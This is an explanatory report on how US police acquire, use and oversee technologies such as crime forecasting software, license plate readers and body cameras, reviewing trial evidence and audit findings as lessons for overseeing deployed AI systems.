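# What Police Use of New Technology Shows About Overseeing Deployed AI Systems

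## How police technology is bought, used and checked

Police technology is the equipment and software that officers use to watch, record and identify people and vehicles, predict crime and, increasingly, write reports. Since about 2008, police in the United States have adopted crime forecasting programs, body cameras, face recognition, gunshot detection microphones, networked license plate readers and, most recently, artificial intelligence (AI) that drafts their reports. Each tool came with a promised safeguard, such as a trial, a council vote, or a rule that an officer must check the output before acting on it. How well those safeguards worked is relevant to the newer problem of overseeing AI systems after an organization deploys them.

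An agency (a police department, sheriff's office or other body that uses the technology) rarely builds its own tools. Joh (2025) notes in *Police Technology Experiments* that most departments lack the resources. They instead buy, license or borrow from a vendor, the company that sells, lends or runs the system. Demand grew as budgets shrank after the 2008 recession and vendors promised more surveillance for less money. Staff shortages now add to the demand. In a survey cited in Axios' *What AI means for the future of policing* (2026), around 75 percent of officers said that understaffing had delayed their backup in emergencies.

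Many police agencies use license plate readers, cameras that record passing plates in a searchable database. The largest vendor, Flock Safety, has contracts with more than 5,000 law enforcement agencies (Michigan Public, 2026). *What We Know*, an analysis for the Pew Research Center (Seets, 2026), put the number of Flock cameras in the country at more than 100,000. The company estimates that its cameras helped with more than 1 million investigations in 2025.

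### The path into an agency

Police agencies often get new tools before anyone has budgeted for them. The best documented way this happens is through federal grants. *Surveillance Policy Making by Procurement* (Crump, 2016) reports that two Department of Homeland Security programs, one for states and one for high-risk cities, awarded about $18 billion between fiscal years 2003 and 2014. Only part of that went to surveillance, and few programs record how much. No law or regulation behind the grants Crump studied required local elected officials to help choose the equipment.

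A city council can approve a purchase without knowing it, as Seattle's did. In 2008 the council authorized the police chief to accept about $3.6 million to train first responders for terrorist attacks. The police spent about $82,500 of it on a small surveillance drone, which the council's ordinance had not mentioned. Council members learned about the drone from the news in 2012, after the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued the federal aviation regulator for its records of drone flights.

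Private donations can pay for police technology without the city council's approval. Many of these gifts come through police foundations, which are charities that raise money for a department. When ProPublica examined them, the foundations in New York and Los Angeles were each giving their police about $3 million a year. Atlanta's foundation paid for cameras across the city. Supporters told ProPublica that such gifts had become indispensable because departments have so little discretionary money. They may well be right, but because the gifts don't come out of the city budget, the council has no spending request to refuse.

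Free trials from vendors are the other common way for police to get technology without outside review. According to the digital rights group EFF, in many places a trial does not trigger the rules that would require police to bring a purchase before anyone outside the department. BuzzFeed News reviewed data on who had used or tested the face recognition tool Clearview AI before February 2020 and found employees of 1,803 publicly funded agencies. In many cases, the agencies' leaders were unaware of it. With general-purpose chatbots, police staff can again use tools their leaders don't know about. Handlogten (2026), in *Are your employees using AI tools you haven’t approved?*, looked for a state or federal rule on police staff using unapproved AI tools and found none.

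Police may also get "free" technology by trading something other than money for it. The Marshall Project (2025) reported that Milwaukee police considered giving software companies 2.5 million jail booking photos in return for $24,000 worth of face recognition licenses. The people in the photos have no part in negotiating such a trade.

After the trial or the grant, the department runs a pilot, a limited deployment that should settle whether the tool is worth having. Police command usually decides where the pilot runs and for how long. Joh argues that most pilots settle nothing because the department has not written down what it expects to happen, what procedure it will follow or what result would count as failure.

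Elected officials often don't vote on a police technology until its contract comes before them, and the vote can be quick. Oakland's council spent two minutes reviewing a center that linked the city's existing surveillance systems. By the time a contract is up for renewal, detectives may rely on the tool, and the grant that paid for it may have run out. In Sumner, Washington, a $50,000 grant covered the first year of a Flock system, after which the city owed roughly $39,000 a year. Voting against a contract does not always end the tool's use. Denver's council unanimously rejected a $666,000 extension of its Flock contract in May 2025, but the mayor's office kept the cameras running while a task force reviewed them.

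Police technology gets the least attention after the contract is signed. In December 2016 San Diego's council approved a $30 million plan for 4,200 "smart streetlights" fitted with cameras. Officials presented the project as a way to save on lighting and gather data on traffic and pedestrians, as NBC 7 reported, and the hearings lasted a few minutes. City staff chose the camera sites for planning purposes, without the police, according to a memorandum from the City of San Diego (2020). Police then began using the footage in investigations, 400 by the department's count, Times of San Diego reported. Two councilmen who had voted for the lights learned of this only when reporters from Voice of San Diego called them. Both thought the footage could be useful to police with the right oversight, but were unhappy that nobody had told them. The city suspended the program in September 2020, when 3,200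 of the lights were in place.

Use drift occurs when a system is used in ways that differ from the use stated when it was approved. It can happen without anyone breaking a rule. Officers use equipment bought with counterterrorism grants on ordinary crime, for example, because the same camera works for both. Software makes drift easier because a vendor can add a feature to cameras that are already installed and an administrator can switch it on. The council that approved the earlier version may never hear of the change.

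The last step is sharing, which may be controlled by a setting in the software. Researchers at the University of Washington (UWCHR, 2025) found that the Border Patrol had apparent access to plate data from at least ten local agencies that had not explicitly authorized it. Officers can also get around limits on their own use of a tool by asking another agency to use it for them, as police in San Francisco and Austin did when they had neighboring agencies run face recognition searches. Some systems involve no public purchase. The Policing Project, which drafts model rules for police, points out that many agencies have access to vehicle cameras owned by homeowner associations.

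Vendor influence is a vendor's power over choices that properly belong to the agency or the public, such as what a tool is for, what data it keeps and who may see the data. It is present at every stage, from purchase to oversight. Some of it comes with the product, because an agency that cannot build the software has to accept much of its design. Some comes through help with paperwork, such as the grant assistance program Flock has with Lexipol, a company that also writes use policies for police. Contracts can also give vendors power, as when San Diego's agreement gave General Electric, which supplied the streetlight cameras, unrestricted rights to the data.

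### Who can look, and what they can force

Several bodies may check a tool once an agency has it, and their powers vary by city. The table shows the usual pattern.

| Who checks | What they can usually see | What they can usually compel |
|---|---|---|
| Police command | Nearly everything the agency records | New rules, discipline, an end to use |
| Inspector general | Internal records and staff, within a legal mandate | A response to published findings; seldom a change |
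| Civilian commission | What the department presents, plus its own inquiries | Policy in some cities; elsewhere it only advises |
| City council | Budgets, contracts, testimony | Refusal of funds, local laws |
| Courts | The evidence in a case that someone brings | Binding orders |
| Press and public | Whatever public records laws open | Nothing directly, though they can sue for records |

In the strict sense, an oversight body is outside the chain of use and has a duty to check it. Police command is part of that chain, so it doesn't qualify. Reporters are outside the chain and have no duty to check it, but in practice they uncover many of the problems.

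An inspector general can check only what officers record. *5 Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing*, by Purves, Davis and Gilbert, describes how Los Angeles had run its crime forecasting program for nearly ten years before the inspector general discovered that officers were recording their time in the predicted zones inconsistently. Without consistent records, nobody could reliably say how much the forecasts had changed patrols.

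Police can often use these tools without a judge's review. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts unreasonable searches, but much of what the tools collect is either visible in public or already held by another company, so police often don't need a warrant. Lawsuits can still limit how police use the data. A California sheriff agreed in a 2022 settlement to stop sharing license plate data with agencies outside the state, and the terms also bind the sheriff's successors, according to the ACLU, the civil liberties group that reported them. Lawsuits can also give the public access to more records. A Georgia court held that the Atlanta Police Foundation, although a private body, must follow public records law for some of its purchases on behalf of police.

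States can also set rules above the level of these local bodies, but they have done so unevenly. Stateline's *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind* reports that more than a dozen states have laws on tools such as face recognition, drones or plate readers, and that there is no consistent national framework. In New Jersey, sponsors of bills on police AI said they wanted to understand how officers use it before choosing restrictions (Janoski, 2026, *NJ lawmakers want safeguards for police use of AI, facial recognition software*).

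### Evaluation and audit

People who promise that a tool "will be reviewed" may mean an evaluation or an audit. An evaluation tests whether the tool achieves its purpose, compared with not having it. An audit checks whether people use and govern the tool as its rules require.

A diet illustrates the difference between an evaluation and an audit. An evaluation would compare the weight of people on the diet with that of similar people who are not on it, while an audit would check whether the dieters are following it, for example by looking in their fridges. Neither check can replace the other, because a person can follow the diet exactly and lose no weight, or break it every weekend and still lose some.

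Chicago's police used a list that scored people on their risk of being involved in gun violence. Researchers evaluated the 2013 pilot and concluded that it did not appear to have reduced such violence. The city's inspector general later examined how the department ran the list, and found that the scores were unreliable and that officers lacked proper training or guidance on what the scores meant. Fixing these problems would have made the list better run, but might not have prevented any shootings.

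### Four tests of real oversight

Real oversight must meet four tests. Someone must be able to see what a system does (sight), judge it against a stated standard (standard), act independently of its users and vendor (independence), and have it changed or stopped (power to stop). A safeguard can meet most of these tests and still fail. A scheduled review or a policy on a website may provide very little oversight.

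San Diego's council had power over the streetlights, but some of its members did not know what police were doing with the footage. Chicago's police department could see its own list but, in Joh's account, had no standard for judging it, meaning a stated hypothesis that a bad result could refute. The department kept using the list until 2019. Police chiefs can usually see how a technology is used and stop it, but they are not independent of the users, because they lead them. Denver's council knew about the cameras, objected specifically to the sharing of data, and answered to voters, but its vote did not turn the cameras off.

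An earlier case in Seattle comes closer to passing. In 2008, police installed cameras in a park with money that the council had not barred them from using for this. The council, though annoyed, agreed to try cameras in three more parks for 21 months to see whether they affected crime. The city auditor evaluated the trial and found no evidence that the cameras had reduced crime, and the council ordered them removed. The evidence was limited because budget cuts left only the first park's cameras working. But the council had set the question beforehand, someone outside the police answered it, and the council acted on the answer. Officials can also stop a technology before it enters general use. *Conn. Officials Freeze Police Use of AI Report‑Writing Tools* describes how Connecticut's prosecutors and police leaders froze AI report writing until someone had tested it.

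### What the policing record can support

Policing is a good place to study oversight partly because mistakes have serious consequences. A wrong match or a bad score can send an officer to someone's door. American policing is also overwhelmingly local, so thousands of agencies make separate choices about similar products. At least 30 cities ended plate reader contracts between early 2025 and February 2026, while many more kept theirs. Because most agencies are public bodies, outsiders can also sometimes get contracts, emails and search records that a private company would never have to release.

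Nearly all of the published evidence, however, comes from the United States, with its local police forces and particular public records laws. It also overrepresents problems. Crump acknowledges that she could study Seattle, Oakland and San Diego because a news outlet or nonprofit had already uncovered something there, and that cases chosen this way cannot support conclusions about cause. Tools that work without incident under sensible rules don't make the news, and neither does misuse that nobody detects, so the true failure rate could be higher or lower than the published cases suggest.

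Controlled studies, which could correct for some of this, are scarce. Around 2021, Purves and colleagues knew of only a handful that tested whether data-driven policing prevents crime, and of just one published study on whether PredPol, a widely used forecasting program, had led to racially skewed arrests. That study found no statistically significant effect. Even camera counts are uncertain, because Flock and its competitors do not publish the number and location of their cameras, as SlashGear's *How Many Flock Cameras Are In The US?* (2026) explains. The available totals come from maps that volunteers fill in one camera at a time.

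## Crime forecasting, 2008–2016: adoption ahead of the evidence

Crime forecasting, often called predictive policing, uses records of past crime to estimate where crime will happen next or who will be involved. Police leaders promoted it before anyone had tested it in the field. In 2009 Charlie Beck, then chief of detectives in Los Angeles, co-wrote an article on what police could learn from Wal-Mart and Amazon about fighting crime in a recession. In November 2011, as Joh recounts, Time magazine named the forecasting program in Santa Cruz, California, one of the year's best inventions. Los Angeles only began its randomized trial of the same kind of forecasting that month.

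### How a place forecast works

Place-based forecasting divides a city into small squares and ranks them by expected crime. PredPol, the program Los Angeles tested, used squares 150 meters on a side, about one city block. Its only inputs were the type, place, date and time of each recorded crime. For each shift, the software marked the 20 highest-ranked squares in a police division as boxes on a map. Commanders printed the map, and officers spent whatever spare time they had in the boxes.

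The model comes from the study of earthquakes. After a quake, the chance of another one nearby rises and then fades, and burglary and car theft show a similar pattern. Statisticians call such a model self-exciting, because each event raises the expected rate of further events for a while. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, give the rate for box n at time t as:

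λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

- λₙ(t) is the expected number of crimes per day in box n at time t.
- μₙ is the box's background rate. It doesn't vary with recent events, and it is high where the past year's records show a lot of crime.
- Σ means a sum over all earlier crimes in the box, and tᵢ is the time of the i-th crime.
- θ is the average number of further crimes that each crime sets off.
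- ω is the speed at which that effect fades, and e is the constant 2.718.

Suppose θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1 per day. Each crime then sets off 0.2 further crimes on average, and its effect halves about every seven days. Box A has a background rate of 0.02 crimes per day and had burglaries two days ago and ten days ago. The more recent burglary adds 0.2 × 0.1 × e^(−0.2), or about 0.016, and the older one adds 0.2 × 0.1 × e^(−1), or about 0.007. The total for Box A is about 0.044. Box B has a higher background rate, 0.04, but no recent crime, so its total is 0.04 and it ranks below Box A. If a week passes without a crime in either box, Box A drops to about 0.032 and Box B overtakes it. Even today's higher predicted rate, in Box A, amounts to only about one crime every 23 days.

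Nobody can observe which crimes set off others, so the software has to estimate this. It starts with guesses for μ, θ and ω and uses them to calculate, for every crime, the probability that it came from the background rate or from a particular earlier crime. It then uses those probabilities to improve the guesses, and repeats both steps until the values settle. In the trials, the software did this every morning with the previous 365 days of data.

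The forecast locations changed less than the formula might suggest. In the Southwest Division of Los Angeles, 97 percent of the boxes reappeared the next day, and 62 percent were still there after 30 days. Officers were therefore mostly given a map of places with a long record of crime.

### The Los Angeles and Kent trials

Mohler and colleagues compared the software with crime analysts, the police staff who study crime maps and reports. In Kent, England, they tested only accuracy. The software and an analyst each chose boxes on 58 days in early 2013, and officers saw neither set. In Maidstone, 9.8 percent of the target crimes fell in the software's boxes and 6.8 percent in the analyst's. In Sevenoaks, the figures were 6.8 and 4.0 percent. A similar test in the Southwest Division gave 4.7 percent for the software and 2.1 percent for the analyst. The software was 1.4 to 2.2 times as accurate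 as the analysts. That is impressive for boxes covering about 0.1 percent of the land in Kent and 1.3 percent in Southwest, although the software still missed at least nine out of ten target crimes.

In Los Angeles the researchers also tested whether the forecasts reduced crime. The trial covered three police divisions at various times between November 2011 and January 2013. Every day the software and an analyst each produced a map, and the officers got one of the two, chosen at random. The maps looked alike, and neither the officers nor their commanders knew there were two kinds. After dropping days when the analyst was absent, the researchers had 510 days to compare.

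Randomizing by day has the advantage of keeping the officers and neighborhoods the same under both conditions. Its drawback is that a patrol on one day could affect crime on the next, when officers may have the other map. The researchers acknowledged this but pointed to earlier evidence that a patrol's effect lasts only about two hours.

The researchers related the daily number of burglaries, car thefts and thefts from vehicles in the whole division to the minutes officers had spent in the boxes. On days with the software's map, every 1,000 minutes of patrol in the boxes was associated with about one fewer crime, or 4.3 fewer crimes per division per week at average patrol levels. The much-quoted 7.4 percent reduction is those 4.3 crimes as a share of the 58.17 per week that the researchers estimated for a division with no patrol in the boxes, so it does not compare the software's maps with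 the analysts' maps.

On days with an analyst's map, the same calculation gives a reduction of about 3.5 percent, which was not statistically significant. The difference between this estimate and the one for the software is smaller than its standard error (treating the two estimates as independent). Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), two of whom had worked on the trial, acknowledge in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* that its data are too imprecise to show that the software cut crime more than the analysts did. In the Foothill Division, police recorded 346 target crimes on the 62 days with the software's map and 347 on the 62 days with the analyst's, although numbers this small could hide a modest benefit.

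Relying on patrol minutes is also a problem because the researchers randomized the maps but not the time officers spent in the boxes. Officers went to the boxes when they were free, and they have less free time on days with many calls. Busy days could therefore have more crime and less patrolling in the boxes even if the patrols prevented nothing.

The paper discloses that five of its seven authors had ties to the vendor, PredPol. George Mohler and Jeffrey Brantingham co-founded the company and had a direct financial stake in it. Martin Short, Andrea Bertozzi and George Tita sat on its board of advisors. The other two, Sean Malinowski and Mark Johnson, worked for the police forces in Los Angeles and Kent. The study was carefully designed, and these ties don't make its results wrong. But independent trials were especially valuable because the people who ran the main test of the product included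 the people who sold it.

Few police chiefs will read the regression table, so how others reported the result also matters. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's guide to crime programs, rates the software "Promising" based on the Los Angeles trial alone. Its summary presents the 7.4 percent as a statistically significant reduction compared with the analysts' patrols, but Mohler and colleagues did not find such a reduction. The paper's projection that Los Angeles could save about $17 million a year likewise assumes that the alternative is no patrol in the boxes. By the same method, patrols with the analysts' maps would save about $8 million.

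### Shreveport and Philadelphia

RAND, a nonprofit research organization, evaluated a 2012 trial in which police in Shreveport, Louisiana, tested their own forecasting model. Once a month, police analysts estimated the probability of a property crime in each 400-foot square. Three districts sent officers on overtime to squares where the probability was 40 percent or higher. Three comparison districts also paid for overtime patrols, but sent them to places where crimes had already clustered. RAND found no statistical evidence that crime fell more in the districts that used forecasts.

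It's hard to tell whether the forecasts failed or the police never used them as planned. Commanders were supposed to meet every month to agree on what officers would do in the colored squares, but the meetings never took place. The command that ran two of the forecasting districts had officers stop people for minor violations and ask them about property crime. The command that ran the remaining district focused on truancy and drugs, which it saw as causes of burglary, and let its officers keep answering ordinary calls. Officer hours also fell from 1,149 in June to 351 in December. Some officers were on leave or injured, others preferred different overtime work, and there were too few cars with air conditioning for the Louisiana summer.

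The trial had one encouraging result. In the first four months, when effort was highest, property crime in the two districts under one command was 35 percent lower than in their comparison districts, a statistically significant difference. RAND thought the command's approach was worth testing again but could not say what caused the difference. The forecasts, the tactics and the additional hours are all possible explanations. The result could also easily be due to chance, because it comes from an exploratory analysis of part of a trial with only six districts.

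Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *The Philadelphia Predictive Policing Experiment*, tested what police should do with a forecast once they have one. They randomly split 20 police districts into four groups of five:

- Officers heard at roll call which three small squares the software had picked, and went there when they could.
- Officers heard the same information, and a marked police car had no duty except to patrol those squares.
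- A plain-clothes unit in an unmarked car watched the squares.
- Officers patrolled as usual, without access to the software.

The trial targeted property crime for three months and violent crime for another three. Only the marked cars showed promise, and only against property crime, which was 31 percent lower than expected in and around the squares. That was about three fewer crimes per district over three months, and the difference was not statistically significant.

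The trial had low statistical power, meaning it was unlikely to detect a real effect. If three crimes are 31 percent of the expected number, a district would have had about ten without the marked car. A count that averages ten will often come out as seven or thirteen by luck, so a real reduction of three is hard to distinguish from chance. The researchers later worked through four alternative designs and found only one with acceptable power, which used larger patrol areas. This makes the software hard to evaluate, because its main selling point is that it narrows the search to a single block, which has too little crime for a convincing test.

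Even a clear success in Philadelphia would not have shown that the forecasts were useful, because the comparison districts had neither the software nor an additional car. A drop in crime might only have shown that a parked police car deters thieves. To isolate the effect of the forecasts, the trial needed some districts where a marked car patrolled known trouble spots picked without the software. None of the trials in Los Angeles, Shreveport and Philadelphia established that forecasting software works better than this simpler method. The simpler method also has a better record. CrimeSolutions rates "hot spots" policing, which concentrates officers where crime is already high, as effective at reducing overall crime.

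### Chicago's list of people

Chicago's gun violence list applied forecasting to people instead of places. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood evaluated the 2013 pilot for RAND in *Predictions put into practice* (2016). The first version of the model used only arrest records to estimate a person's risk of becoming a homicide victim. It counted the homicide victims who had been arrested with that person, and those who had been arrested with one of the person's co-arrestees. Recent arrests counted for more. Police staff then adjusted the results by hand and sent district commanders a list of 426 people in March 2013.

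Headquarters told the commanders they were accountable for acting on the list but gave them almost no guidance on how. The researchers watched 48 presentations at the meetings where commanders answered for their districts, and in more than two-thirds of the presentations nobody mentioned the list. In interviews, commanders said they mostly told officers to visit people on the list at home or approach them if they happened to see them.

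The department would not choose people for the list at random, so the researchers compared people on it with others who had similar risk scores and arrest histories but had been left off. Over the following year, those on the list were 39 percent more likely to have recorded contact with the police, but no less likely to be shot or killed. Homicides in the city had started falling months before the list came out and continued to fall afterward.

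People on the list were, however, 2.88 times as likely as the comparison group to be arrested for a shooting. This estimate rests on only nine arrested people, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The police attributed the difference to officers looking through the list for suspects after a shooting. That fits the researchers' finding that the additional contact with police did not account for the arrests.

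Within about a year, a model that estimated who might be killed had become a way to find suspects, a clear case of use drift. Saunders and colleagues suggest that this new use may have served justice by helping police identify more shooters. It could also have drawn police attention to people on the list while equally plausible suspects went unexamined, and nine arrests are too few to tell.

The list also shows that a forecast of a rare event can be much better than guessing and still be of little use. In the year after its release, 0.7 percent of the people on it were killed, compared with 0.003 percent of residents with no criminal record. Yet only three of the city's 405 homicide victims that year were on the list. Even a program that prevented all three deaths would have had to reach 142 people for each life saved.

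### Feedback loops

The best-known objection to crime forecasting is that a forecast can create the evidence that seems to confirm it. Police records show the crime that police learn about, which depends partly on where officers go. If officers go to a neighborhood because of a forecast, they will record more crime there, and the next forecast may pick the same neighborhood again.

Suppose that two districts, A and B, have the same amount of drug dealing. Ordinary patrols record 10 offenses a month in each, and one extra car records 5 more wherever it goes. Every month, the department sends the car to the district with more offenses on record. By chance, District A starts with 11 and District B with 10, so the car goes to A. After one month the totals are 26 and 20. After a year they are 191 and 130, and the car has never been to B. Anyone judging by the records would conclude that A had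 almost 50% more drug crime.

Brantingham and colleagues describe how Lum and Isaac (2016) simulated this process by running PredPol's type of model on drug arrests in Oakland. Each arrest raised the expected crime in its square, which would draw more police there and could lead to more arrests. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign and colleagues, 2018) examines the same problem. CrimeSolutions cites it for the point that crimes officers discover in the forecast areas go back into the data, which completes the loop.

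A real case occurred in Los Angeles under LASER, a separate program that scored people from 2011 to 2019. A person got five points for being on parole or in a gang, for example, and one point for every "quality police contact" in the past two years. Officers could therefore raise a man's score by stopping him, and the higher score gave them a reason to stop him again. Joh quotes an officer who planned to do this every couple of weeks, explaining, "It's one point for every police contact."

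PredPol's developers replied that their model did not work this way. Brantingham and colleagues point out that the Los Angeles trial used burglaries, car thefts and thefts from vehicles, which victims mostly report themselves. Any loop would then lead police toward places where residents were asking for help. In the two-district example, suppose residents report 10 burglaries a month in each district regardless of where the car is. The gap between the totals then stays at one instead of growing. If the car prevents even one burglary a month in District A, District B's total soon catches up and the car goes there.

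For these crimes the reply is largely right, because people usually discover for themselves that their car has been stolen. But some forecasts also used data that depended on police activity. According to CrimeSolutions, PredPol's data included incidents that police had discovered as well as those that residents had reported. Shreveport's model used juvenile arrests, and Chicago's first list depended entirely on arrests. Victims' reports have gaps too, as Mohler and colleagues acknowledge. Their comparison between software and analysts is still sound, since both faced the same gaps, but the gaps affect where patrols go, because a neighborhood whose residents have stopped calling the police will look safer than it is.

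The same paper by Brantingham and colleagues found that PredPol led to no significant racial skew in arrests. It compared days in the Los Angeles trial when officers used the software's map with days when they used an analyst's. Arrests inside the mapped boxes roughly doubled on the software's days, but the software's boxes also had more crime. Arrests per reported crime were about the same as on the analyst's days in two divisions and lower in the third.

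This is useful evidence that the software did not make the pattern of arrests worse than the analysts' maps did. It cannot show whether the pattern was fair to begin with, as the authors acknowledge, and it leaves out stops and searches that did not end in arrest. The trial was a poor test for a feedback loop, which needs time to build up, because no division took part for more than eight months and officers followed the software's map on only about half of the days. The authors add that pessimism may be warranted if police give such a model data on arrests or on offenses that officers can choose whether to pursue.

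### Experiments without an experiment's protections

Joh argues that when police adopt an unproven tool to see whether it works, they are experimenting on the people they police. Such a study in medicine or psychology would normally undergo outside review, based largely on the Belmont Report, which a US national commission published in 1979. Under its principles, researchers should respect people's own choices, keep harm low relative to benefit, and avoid placing the burdens of research unfairly on some groups. A police department adopting a risk list has no comparable duties. Joh notes that departments often try these tools first in poor, mostly Black and Hispanic neighborhoods.

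Joh proposes that police accept similar limits. Before a trial, someone would review whether testing on the public is justified. During the trial, police would test a written hypothesis and follow a written protocol. Afterward, they would have to evaluate the results, including unexpected harms, and stop using any tool that had failed.

Chicago's list fits this criticism closely. The department kept using it for about three years after Saunders and colleagues published their results, and kept revising the model. The developers reported that 29 percent of the 400 people ranked highest by a later version were involved in gun violence within 18 months, which would be a large improvement in accuracy. But neither the department nor RAND evaluated any of the four later versions, so the better predictions may have prevented no more shootings than the first ones did.

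The criticism applies less to the Los Angeles trial, which had a clear hypothesis, random assignment and published results. But Mohler and colleagues did not name any result that would lead the police to stop using the software.

Joh's proposal would need a threshold for when a new tool counts as an experiment, because police commanders change patrol routes all the time and few people would want an ethics board to approve each change. Consent is also a problem, because residents cannot opt out of being policed the way a patient can leave a drug trial.

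A rule requiring police to end failed experiments is hardest to apply when a trial is inconclusive. In Shreveport the police did not carry out the plan, and in Philadelphia there was too little crime in the squares to measure an effect. Neither trial proved that forecasting fails, but neither gave a police department good reason to pay for it. A stopping rule would have to state in advance whether police must drop a tool that has not shown a benefit, or may keep it until someone shows that it doesn't work.

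## Body cameras, 2012–2026: recording without regular review

Police bought forecasting software to find crime, but much of the public wanted body cameras as a check on the police. Departments began buying them in earnest after an officer killed Michael Brown, a Black 18-year-old, in Ferguson, Missouri, in 2014. Activists hoped the cameras would bring real change, according to MIT Technology Review's *AI was supposed to make police bodycams better. What happened?* (2024). Over the next decade, the US Justice Department gave about 1,000 departments more than $184 million for them. The grants came without conditions, such as a requirement to make footage public, a reporter said in a broadcast carried by WUWM (2023).

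A body camera can improve policing in two ways. Officers may behave better because they think someone might watch the recording, which researchers call a "civilizing effect." Or someone may watch the recording, find misconduct and act on it.

### The trials in Rialto and Washington

*The Effect of Police Body-Worn Cameras on Use of Force* (Ariel, Farrar and Sutherland, 2014) reported the first randomized trial of body cameras, in Rialto, California, a city of about 100,000 people. For a year from February 2012, the researchers randomly chose the shifts in which the city's 54 frontline officers would wear cameras. Officers used force 8 times in 489 shifts with cameras and 17 times in 499 shifts without them. Complaints against the police fell from 24 in the year before the trial to 3 during it.

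These results are weaker than they look. The estimated rate of force was about twice as high without cameras, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.91 to 4.78 times, a range that includes no difference between the two. A second calculation, based on officers' contacts with the public, was statistically significant. The drop in complaints is only a year-to-year comparison. Within the trial, two of the three complaints came from shifts with cameras.

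Force also fell in the shifts without cameras. Rialto had recorded 67 incidents in the year before the trial, so about 33 would be expected in half the shifts, but only 17 occurred in those without cameras. The researchers suspected spillover, since the same officers worked both kinds of shift and may have kept their habits from the camera shifts. That is plausible, but without a comparison city they could not rule out some other change in the department. Farrar was also Rialto's police chief, and Taser (now Axon) helped supply the cameras.

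*A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras* (Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock, 2019) reports a much larger trial in Washington, D.C., which randomly assigned cameras to 1,189 of 2,224 officers. The researchers tracked each police district for about seven months after its cameras arrived in 2015 or 2016. They published their analysis plan before getting the results, so they could not pick the most favorable comparison afterward.

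Officers with cameras used force slightly more often, by an estimated 74 incidents per 1,000 officers per year (standard error 87), and drew 57 more complaints per 1,000 officers (standard error 41). None of the differences measured, including those in arrests and prosecutions, was statistically significant.

Spillover could have hidden an effect in Washington too, because officers with and without cameras attended about a third of calls together. But force and complaints did not fall in either group after the cameras arrived. The researchers also doubted that officers were failing to record, because on 98 percent of days in 2016 the department averaged at least one video for every call that an officer with a camera attended. The average could still hide some failures, since two videos of one call would offset a call with none.

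Yokum and colleagues measured the effect of giving officers cameras, but they did not test whether officers would behave differently if supervisors regularly watched the footage.

Later studies have not settled the question. *Body-Worn Cameras' Effects on Police Officers and Citizen Behavior* (2020), by Cynthia Lum and colleagues, reviewed 30 studies and concluded that cameras, as police were using them, may not substantially change most behavior by officers or the public. But giving officers less choice about when to record may reduce their use of force, according to a summary by the Crime and Justice Research Alliance.

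Jefferys, Crubaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis Findings*, pooled 18 studies of police reforms, ten of them on cameras. The reforms were associated with 11 percent less force, but the confidence interval ran from 25 percent less to 5 percent more. In two camera trials where officers had volunteered, force and complaints fell by 31 percent. In studies where participation was mandatory, they fell by about 8 percent, which was not statistically significant. Volunteers may be more willing to turn their cameras on. If so, cameras have the most effect on the officers who need them least, though the difference between the two sets of studies could also be due to chance.

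Results may also vary because a department where officers rarely use excessive force has less room to improve, and departments that bought cameras early may have differed from those that bought them later. Supervision could matter as well, but Jefferys and colleagues found that researchers rarely check how departments carry out a reform, which makes it hard to explain why cameras seem to help in some cities but not others.

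### From recording to accountability

Footage can hold an officer to account only if the officer turns the camera on, the department keeps the video, someone selects it, someone watches it, and someone with authority acts on it. Auditors have found problems at every step.

Often the first problem is that officers don't start recording. In Atlanta, they had to press a button twice to do so. *Performance Audit* (2018), from the Atlanta City Auditor's Office, reports that officers with cameras captured video for only 33 percent of dispatched calls between November 2017 and May 2018. The auditors suggested a benchmark of 80 percent. In a random sample of 150 videos, officers had started 61 percent at the right time and stopped 47 percent at the right time.

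In Los Angeles, 22 percent of officers failed to turn on their cameras promptly in incidents involving force, according to the Los Angeles Times' *22% of LAPD officers failed to promptly activate body cameras* (2021). The city's inspector general later examined 300 traffic stops that gang officers made in 2023. The LA Local (2026) reported that officers had not properly activated their cameras in about 28 percent of encounters.

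Departments can also lose footage they have already stored. Atlanta's system set a deletion date for each video based on the category the officer gave it, such as arrest or traffic stop. In the auditors' sample, officers had put 22 videos in the wrong category, so the system could have deleted them too early. Staff were supposed to check videos before deletion but checked fewer than 1 percent. People who should not have had permission to delete videos deleted 64 of them. During the audit, the department began keeping all footage for at least five years.

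Most of the footage that departments keep goes unwatched. Atlanta's supervisors reviewed 2 percent of the nearly 492,000 videos that officers uploaded over 18 months. In the first months of St. Paul's program, officers recorded 87,544 videos, according to Government Technology. Supervisors and investigators watched parts of 2,477 of them, or about 3 percent, and a review committee watched another 72 in full.

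When supervisors watch video, it is often because they already know something went wrong. In 2015 the Los Angeles inspector general found that police generally reviewed patrol car video only after a complaint or a critical incident, such as a shooting or pursuit, according to Police Magazine's *LAPD Not Sufficiently Checking Patrol Car Videos for Officer Misconduct, Audit Finds* (2015). This is a sensible use of limited time, but it misses misconduct that nobody reports.

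Chicago tried to solve this by requiring certain lieutenants to review one randomly chosen recording on every tour of duty. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Chicago Police Department’s Random Reviews of Body-Worn Camera Recordings* (2019) covers seven districts over five months. Only three districts reported specific numbers of reviews, and none of the three had completed every required review. The department had no standard way to pick videos at random, and CBS News reported that some supervisors chose shorter ones. The committee responsible for the program had also skipped two quarterly meetings.

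Even a random sample of videos leaves out encounters that officers never recorded. To find those, a reviewer has to compare the videos with dispatch records, as Atlanta's auditors did. In a follow-up, the Chicago Office of Inspector General found that police still had no policy for identifying incidents that officers should have recorded but had not.

A reviewer who finds misconduct may be unable to act on it. ProPublica reported that Philadelphia's police department barred supervisors from disciplining officers based on spot checks of footage, a rule the police union had sought. In Los Angeles, the inspector general's office audited the 2023 gang unit stops in 2024, but the findings did not come before the police commission in public until September 2026. One commissioner complained that, by then, nobody could tell what the unit was currently doing.

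### Who uses the footage and who controls it

The systems that store footage suit criminal cases better than oversight. Atlanta officers gave every video a case number, so a prosecutor can look up the video of an arrest, but a supervisor who wants to know which officers insult people has no such label to search for. Newer products also help police use the recordings, including software that drafts reports from camera audio. In November 2026, Sacramento renewed its contract with Axon for $17.7 million, including AI video tools and drone detection (Wu, 2026, *Sacramento’s $17.7M Axon contract buys body cameras, AI video tools*).

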